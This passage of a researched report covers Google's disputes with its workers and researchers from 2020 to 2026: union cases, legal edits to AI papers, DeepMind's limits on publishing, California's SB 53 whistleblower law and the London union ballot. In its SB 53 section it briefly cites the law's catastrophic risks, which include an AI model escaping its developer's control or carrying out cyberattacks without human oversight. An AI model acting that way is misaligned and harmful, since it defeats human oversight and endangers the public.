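The parties settled on 31 March, so the NLRB never ruled on whether Google had broken the law. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Google, Modis Must Post Notices Informing Workers of Rights* (2021), the settlement required the companies to remove the suspension from Wait's file and post notices telling workers at the site that they could discuss pay and join a union.

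Wait had a much easier case than Mitchell. The right to discuss wages is well established, and her supervisor had put the ban in writing. Managers accused Wait, like Mitchell, of breaching confidentiality, but she told Abril "there is nothing proprietary about a water bottle". By contrast, Google said Mitchell had taken colleagues' private data. Wait's job also gave the companies little basis for calling her a supervisor.

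The technician was also easier to reinstate than Mitchell. The companies had to return her to her post and tell staff about rights they already had. Reinstating Mitchell would have meant returning a prominent critic to the leadership of a team that Google was reorganising under someone else.

The union also did more for Wait than for Mitchell. It filed a charge within a week of Wait's suspension, but apparently filed none in the month between Mitchell's suspension and her dismissal. The union may have thought that Mitchell counted as a supervisor, or she may have preferred to rely on her own lawyers. Either way, Mitchell's case does not show that a charge would have failed. The strength of Wait's case probably explains most of the difference in outcome, since the companies took her back before anyone had ruled on it.

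### A union without bargaining rights

Janice Fine, who studies worker organising at Rutgers University, told Abril that the union had power despite its minority status, because no one was better placed than insiders to damage a company's reputation. She said it could expose unethical projects, organise work stoppages and help governments with their antitrust investigations of Google.

A minority union can also bring together engineers, cleaners and contractors who work for different employers and would normally vote in separate elections. And it can campaign on any issue. An employer has to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, which might not include how the employer reviews research papers. In its first week, the Alphabet Workers Union campaigned on an issue that had little to do with employment terms when it called YouTube's response to the attack on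 the US Capitol "lackluster".

Most of the powers Fine listed require many participants or someone willing to take a serious risk. The union had 900 members by April 2021, and a stoppage by members scattered across Alphabet would hardly slow the company down. An employee who exposed a confidential project would give Google grounds to fire them like those it gave for firing Mitchell. Google's director of people operations, Kara Silverstein, said that the company would "continue engaging directly with all our employees". Without bargaining rights, the union could not make it do anything else.

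The lack of a union contract matters most for someone in Mitchell's position. Union contracts commonly require an employer to show good cause for a dismissal and let an outside arbitrator review it. An arbitrator might have examined the files that the public has never seen. However, bargaining units exclude supervisors too, so even a recognised union might not have been able to protect Mitchell in this way.

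The union has since won bargaining rights for some groups of contractors, with mixed results. Workers on YouTube Music voted unanimously for the union in April 2023. Google refused to bargain, and the NLRB ruled the refusal unlawful. In February 2024, the workers learned they were losing their jobs while some of them were testifying to Austin's city council, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Google Lays Off Union Workers at YouTube Music* (2024). Google said they were not its employees and that a contract had simply ended. The next year, it was still arguing in a federal appeals court that it had no duty to bargain, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Google to fight NLRB over joint employer finding in D.C. circuit* (2025). A smaller group at the contractor Accenture got an agreement with permanent remote work and a ban on recording their keystrokes, but Accenture signed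 it without Google.

Informal organising has sometimes worked as well. Modis staff at Google's data centres won back a $200 weekly attendance bonus in late 2021 after campaigning for it, according to the Alphabet Workers Union. But the legal route that helped Wait has become less reliable. Parrish (2025) argued that the nomination of a new general counsel had left the NLRB powerless to help technology workers. That may be an overstatement, but a union that cannot bargain has more to lose than most if the agency stops enforcing the law.

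### Job security and AI in schools

The union is now part of CWA Local 9009 and has an elected executive board, to which it attributes its statement on layoffs at Meta (Alphabet Workers Union, 2026). Its current size is unclear because the latest available membership figure, 1,200, dates from October 2022. Silicon Valley's office workers still largely stay out of unions, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026).

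The union's petitions reach far more people than that. In January 2025 members began a campaign called Googlers for Job Security, which had more than 2,000 supporters by October, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement on UX Layoffs* (2025). By July 2026 more than 4,500 workers had signed its petition, compared with the 2,695 who signed for Gebru, though over a much longer period. The signers want guaranteed severance, the option of taking it as paid leave, and voluntary buyouts before any compulsory layoffs. They also want Google to end what they describe as quotas for performance ratings, which the company denies using.

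Koul, by then the union's president, delivered the petition to Sundar Pichai's office that month. According to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026), she said workers mostly met closed doors, though a staff member agreed to pass the petition on. The union says Google has offered buyouts to more than 70,000 workers since the campaign began, and counts this as a win. The campaign may have contributed, but buyouts also let a company shrink with less bad publicity, and Google has continued to make compulsory job cuts.

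In November 2026 the union again took up how Google uses its workers' AI. On 19 November it publicly objected to Google's announcement that schools would have to accept AI features if they wanted its search engine, Washenko (2026) reported in *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*. The union's petition, "Let Students Search", asks Google to let schools turn the AI off and keep Search. Koul said decisions about AI in a classroom belonged to "the educators leading it", according to Young (2026) in *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule*. The union added that angering schools could endanger the jobs of the staff who serve them.

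*Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) reports that more than 550 employees had signed by 21 November, and that parents and educators had protested outside Google offices in six cities. This is close to the alliance between workers and outside groups that Hahne recommended in his Alphabet Workers newsletter. The pressure was still growing on 1 December, when *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reported objections from school districts and policymakers. Google has said its approach "isn't final", but it has not withdrawn the rule.

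## What changed in Google's rules on research

The petitioners of December 2020 wanted clearer rules and more freedom to publish, but Google had begun tightening its rules six months before Gebru left. The company already had to approve every paper before publication, to catch problems such as leaked trade secrets. In June 2020, according to three employees, it added a "sensitive topics" review. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters report, says that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up a listed topic.

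The list covered dozens of subjects, including face analysis, sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, and any study of bias in Google's own services. It also included the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Google had reason to worry about this, since it answers to regulators in many countries. But the Ethical AI team routinely worked on many of the listed subjects, so the extra scrutiny fell heavily on people Google paid to look for harm. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the new review.

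### The lawyers' edits

In at least three cases, Reuters found, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper dealt with recommendation systems like YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added that they need not hide "the real challenges". The draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation, discriminate and deepen political polarisation. The published version says instead that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Another paper, on software for understanding foreign languages, softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked for the change.

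The most is known about the third paper, "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models". It showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A draft described how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The researchers removed the discussion of those legal risks after a review that took more than 100 emails.

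One of them, Nicholas Carlini, described the edits to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February 2021, in an email that Reuters saw. According to BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, he wrote that lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". The authors also had to delete references to Google technology, the words "breach" and "sensitive", and their finding that the AI leaked copyrighted content. Carlini wrote that when a lawyer makes academics' worries sound nicer, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in".

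Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no issue with the subject, but had edited the paper thoroughly because it found some legal terms used inaccurately. That explains some of the changes better than others. "Breach" can have a legal meaning, and a plaintiff could quote a Google paper on copyright against Google. But "concerns" is not a legal term, and "considerations" is no more accurate. Google did let the researchers publish, so readers still learned that language models can leak their training data, though the warning was milder.

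### The concessions of 19 February 2021

On the day Google fired Mitchell, its research executives tried to regain their staff's trust. At a recorded meeting, Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said teams were testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and help authors through the review. She said it would be ready by the end of June, three months after the Ethical AI team's deadline for clearer rules, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Johnson also said a consulting firm would assess racial equity in the AI organisation. Croak, newly in charge of ten teams, asked staff to hold her "fully responsible" for improving the situation.

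Dean also sent a memo that closed the investigation Pichai had announced in December. Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits*, a repost of a CNN story, quotes him admitting that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity". He regretted that some employees now wondered whether they belonged at the company. But he still objected to the paper, complaining at the meeting about energy figures "off by close to a factor of a hundred". One employee called the memo "a non-apology", and Gebru replied on Twitter that Google was now promising some of the things she had presumably been fired for requesting, "without holding anyone accountable".

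Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates several of the changes to the period after "a prominent researcher left", but does not name Gebru.

| Promise in February 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Clearer rules for sensitive research | Google said it had made its review more consistent and transparent, but did not describe the new process |
| Risk questionnaire by the end of June | Unknown |
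| Human resources review of sensitive exits | Google appointed specialists |
| More than double the retention staff | Done, according to Google |
| Judge vice presidents partly on diversity | Done, according to Google |
| Responsible AI teams under Croak | Google combined the teams into a group that was growing to 200 people |
| Racial equity assessment | Unknown |

The promises that Google says it kept were mostly about personnel. The promise about research, which mattered most to the petitioners, is the hardest to check. Bloomberg reported that another of Dean's memos that February gave lawyers a permanent role in sensitive research and a prominent part in informing research leaders' decisions. This formalized the influence of lawyers that Carlini had complained about.

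Dean also told the ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said he meant they should discuss existing techniques, not invent new ones. That is a fair thing to ask of a paper, although researchers often find a harm before anyone knows how to fix it.

A study that Gebru had started shows how much control the company kept. In 2020 she wanted to use data from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to find out whether its software detected pedestrians of some skin tones better than others. Months of meetings with Waymo and lawyers followed. The study was going ahead by April 2021, but Waymo would review the results and decide whether the researchers could publish them.

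### How the petition's demands fared

Google partly met the demand that Dean and Kacholia explain themselves to the Ethical AI team. Dean emailed the whole research organisation several times and held large meetings, but people inside the company told Bloomberg that he had not responded to requests to discuss the matter one to one. It is unclear whether he and Kacholia ever gave the team the explanation the petitioners wanted.

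Google did not meet the demand for a public explanation. It offered only Dean's email, which the petitioners had already rejected. The public learned from a leaked memo that the investigation had ended, and Google declined to comment.

Google partly met the demand on research integrity. It promised clearer guidelines and later said it had improved the process. But it made no "unequivocal commitment" to academic freedom, and a permanent role for lawyers is hard to reconcile with one. Google still published work on a subject covered in Gebru's paper. Its 2021 update lists a publication on the environmental impact of large models among the year's research, though this doesn't show that Google would have approved a paper that reached Gebru's conclusions.

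Two employees had quit over Gebru's exit by the time of Dean's memo. Samy Bengio, who had managed hundreds of researchers, resigned on 6 April. The Ethical AI team had asked to keep him as its manager. Hanna said the team was still "in a holding pattern", and she and Baker left the following February. In an internal poll seen by Bloomberg, Dean's approval among his staff on diversity and inclusion had fallen by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%.

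### Satrajit Chatterjee's dismissal

In March 2022, a year after the concessions, Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, another researcher who had challenged its work. He had led work on a paper that cast doubt on the key claims of a 2021 study in the journal Nature, in which Google researchers found that AI could design certain parts of computer chips better than people could. According to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings*, Google let him and his colleagues write the paper after they expressed reservations, but a resolution committee rejected it. Chatterjee's group hoped to take the matter to Pichai and Alphabet's board.

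Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row* reports that Google said it had "terminated" Chatterjee "with cause" and would not elaborate. The cause may have been unrelated to the paper. Still, Chatterjee seems to have had more of a hearing than Gebru did, because Google allowed the rebuttal and sent the dispute to a committee, although the committee was Google's own and he was criticising a Google study.

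Chatterjee then sued. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) relied partly on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023) reports that a judge tentatively refused to throw the case out in July 2023. The judge thought Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something illegal. The ruling did not decide whether his allegations were true, and it is unclear how the case ended.

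### Competition after ChatGPT

In 2021 a council of senior Google executives decided that research on large language models could "continue cautiously", but that the company should not launch any such model without a full review under its AI principles. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", according to Fortune (2026). In 2023 it merged Google Brain, where Gebru had worked, with its London-based laboratory DeepMind to form Google DeepMind.

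By April 2025 Google DeepMind had made it considerably harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the Financial Times reported the change after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the scientists on the transformer, the 2017 design that underlies most language models: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

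Withholding a technique from rivals is different from having a lawyer edit a paper to make a danger sound milder. Most companies keep valuable inventions to themselves for a while, and Google had been unusually generous in sharing its own. But researchers also said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which is much closer to what the protesters objected to in 2020. DeepMind had reportedly also withheld research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so protecting Google's image cannot have been its only motive.

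The commercial pressure has not eased. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had, within a year, reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* describes this as part of an overhaul of DeepMind's research strategy. There is no sign that Google has lifted the 2025 restrictions.

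Competition best explains this later tightening. The scientists who described it gave that reason, and the tightening followed a direct threat to Google's main business. The causes of the 2021 concessions are harder to separate. Employees signed petitions and also gave reporters the emails, internal pages and recording behind the most damaging articles, so worker pressure and press coverage overlapped. The Alphabet Workers Union cannot have started the process, because Pichai had announced his investigation and Dean had said Google was improving its paper reviews before the union went public. The union may have added to the pressure afterwards.

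### What California's whistleblower law would have covered

The Google Walkout organisers had also asked legislators to protect AI researchers who speak out. California did so in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists and must report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

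The definitions make this protection much narrower than it sounds. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The catastrophic risks include an AI model escaping its developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder or theft if a person did it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees are protected only when they report violations of the law itself.

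The law would not have protected Gebru's or Mitchell's complaints. The complaints were serious, but none concerned a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and it is doubtful that either woman was a covered employee. Gebru did complain to a superior, which the law allows. A conference paper or a post on Twitter would not have been a protected report, whatever its subject.

Earlier drafts would have covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That would have removed one obstacle for the two women, but they would still have had to show a catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's summary, the final law does require large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and it lets those who win in court recover their lawyers' fees. But critics writing in Tech Policy Press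 note that it doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, and they expect its many qualifications to make lawsuits long and expensive.

The older law that Chatterjee used might have helped them more. Discrimination at work is illegal, so a complaint about it fits a general whistleblower law more easily than a complaint about AI catastrophes does. A warning that language models absorb prejudice or use too much energy would be harder to fit under either law, because a company can build such models without obviously breaking any rule.

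### The union ballot at Google DeepMind

California's law does not help most researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, since it applies only to employees whose contracts fall under Californian law. Some of them are trying to form a union instead. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped a promise not to use AI for purposes such as weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. They object most to Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. The organisers have not publicly traced the campaign back to Gebru or Mitchell.

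The union drive at Google DeepMind gathered pace in April 2026, after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at the laboratory then backed a bid for recognition. Only members voted, so the figure is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff think. The union is British and separate from the Alphabet Workers Union's American parent. Its members at the laboratory want Google to restore its promise on weapons, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

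The right to refuse work would have helped an engineer who objected to a military contract more than it would have helped Gebru, who wanted to publish research.

London staff have also been fighting over what they may say in public. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had supported the union, resigned in October 2026 because of the military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she urged her colleagues to "stay human". She also made public an employment contract that barred researchers from criticising the company for life. Dozens of employees discussed the clause internally, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if no court would enforce it.

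*Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Google said it did not enforce the restrictions against former employees and had changed its terms for new ones. At first it left existing contracts unchanged. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) says that by 1 December Google was looking to amend those too, and credits Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn's account is sympathetic to the organisers and relies partly on anonymous employees, but the timing supports it.

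The union has moved more slowly. Talks about voluntary recognition failed, and on 12 November the unions Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official said management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. The union would represent 1,200 staff according to Steinhorn, or about 1,000 according to Bot Mutiny.

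The vote had not taken place by the start of December. Google would have to respect the result, but the two sides already disagree about what a union could negotiate. According to Steinhorn, Google's position is that bargaining would cover matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not which contracts or technologies employees work on. If Google is right, staff could win the vote and still need the company's consent to get the right to refuse.
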